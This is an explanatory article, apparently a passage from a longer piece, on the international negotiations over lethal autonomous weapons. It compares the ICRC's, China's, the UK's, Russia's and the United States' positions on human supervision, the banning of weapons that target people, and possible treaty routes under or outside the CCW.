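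Reports of how many countries wanted a treaty count different things. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker position. The 98 may include countries that are not among the CCW's 128 parties, as the campaign's August count did, so dividing 98 by 128 could be misleading. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the highest figure, but voting for a UN General Assembly resolution does not commit a country to accept a treaty.

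### Which levels would each side allow?

None of the main positions includes a ban on weapons with a human in the loop. They differ on how much supervision other weapons need and whether a weapon may target people.

| | On the loop | Out of the loop | Choosing people as targets | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Yes, within strict limits | Only if predictable and within strict limits | Ban | Yes |
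| States seeking a treaty | Mostly the same approach | Mostly the same approach | Views differ | Yes |
| United States | Yes, with some defensive uses exempt from senior review | Yes, after senior review | Possible after senior review | No; voluntary norms |
| Russia | Yes, under existing law | Yes, under existing law | No separate ban | No |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Yes | Yes, if preset limits give people enough involvement | No separate ban | No; existing law is enough |
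| China (2022) | Yes, if people can suspend the weapon | Ban only weapons that combine five traits | No separate ban | Yes, in principle |

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, proposes two tiers of rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. The second would limit all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. These tiers do not depend on whether a human is in the loop. The ICRC says explicitly that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

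Under these rules, a ship could keep Phalanx, which fires for a few minutes at missiles close to the ship. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut would be illegal because they attacked people. Harpy attacks radars, so it would be legal if it stayed within the limits on time and area, but flying over a large area for nine hours might exceed them. The munitions in the logging valley could have searched the quarry, as the planner intended at noon, but probably not the road beside the sawmill.

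Whether a weapon falls under the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on what its user can foresee. A missile that flies one of four approved routes at random would be allowed, because its planner knows the target and the possible routes. The ban would probably cover a munition that keeps learning in the field. Weapons with fixed software that have been tested in most but not all conditions are harder to classify. The ICRC writes that AI "exponentially increases unpredictability" but doesn't specify how much unpredictability is acceptable, so negotiators would still need to agree on a limit.

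In a 2022 paper for the CCW experts, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. A weapon must have all five of these traits: it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Adding an abort command would take a munition outside the definition, even if jamming made the command useless. China could therefore support a ban while developing most of the weapons that its critics worry about.

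The United Kingdom wants "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2022 policy accepts either real-time supervision or control through limits set in advance, and the second option permits a weapon with the human out of the loop. That year it also joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in a proposal for principles and good practices, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The British approach suits heavily jammed areas, but how much control people keep depends on how narrow the limits are.

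Russia argues more explicitly from military advantage. According to JURIST, it cited an earlier paper of its own in which it argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia has also tried to restrict its critics. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate wanted non-governmental groups to speak only about their specialities and make no accusations against states, according to a machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

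The countries that have the technology were generally reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They would give up an ability they already have, while countries without such weapons would mainly give up the option of having them and would gain some protection. This doesn't make either side's legal argument wrong, but it helps explain why they still disagree after ten years of discussion.

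The ICRC disputes the argument from military advantage. It says that promoters often promise more precise and humane weapons, but that recent high-technology wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair challenge to the promise, but it doesn't show the effects of autonomous weapons, because most of the weapons in those wars had operators. The ICRC also points to blinding lasers, which a CCW protocol banned before their use became widespread. That precedent is weaker than it was a few years ago, because Russia has probably already used out-of-the-loop weapons in Ukraine.

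### Could states act without consensus?

Article 8 of the CCW allows a majority of its parties, currently at least 65, to call a conference on a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots pointed out in August. The 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate could call one if at least 65 of them agreed to use this route. However, the conference would have to settle its own rules, and Russia could insist on consensus there too.

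Supporters could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Opponents couldn't block it, but it would bind only the countries that joined. It might still influence other countries by making it harder for them to buy parts, sell weapons or fight alongside allies that had accepted the rules.

Governments can also leave such treaties when they feel threatened. According to ThePrint, several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of threats from Russia. They had accepted for years that the danger to civilians outweighed the military value of mines, but changed their minds when they thought they might need mines to defend their territory.
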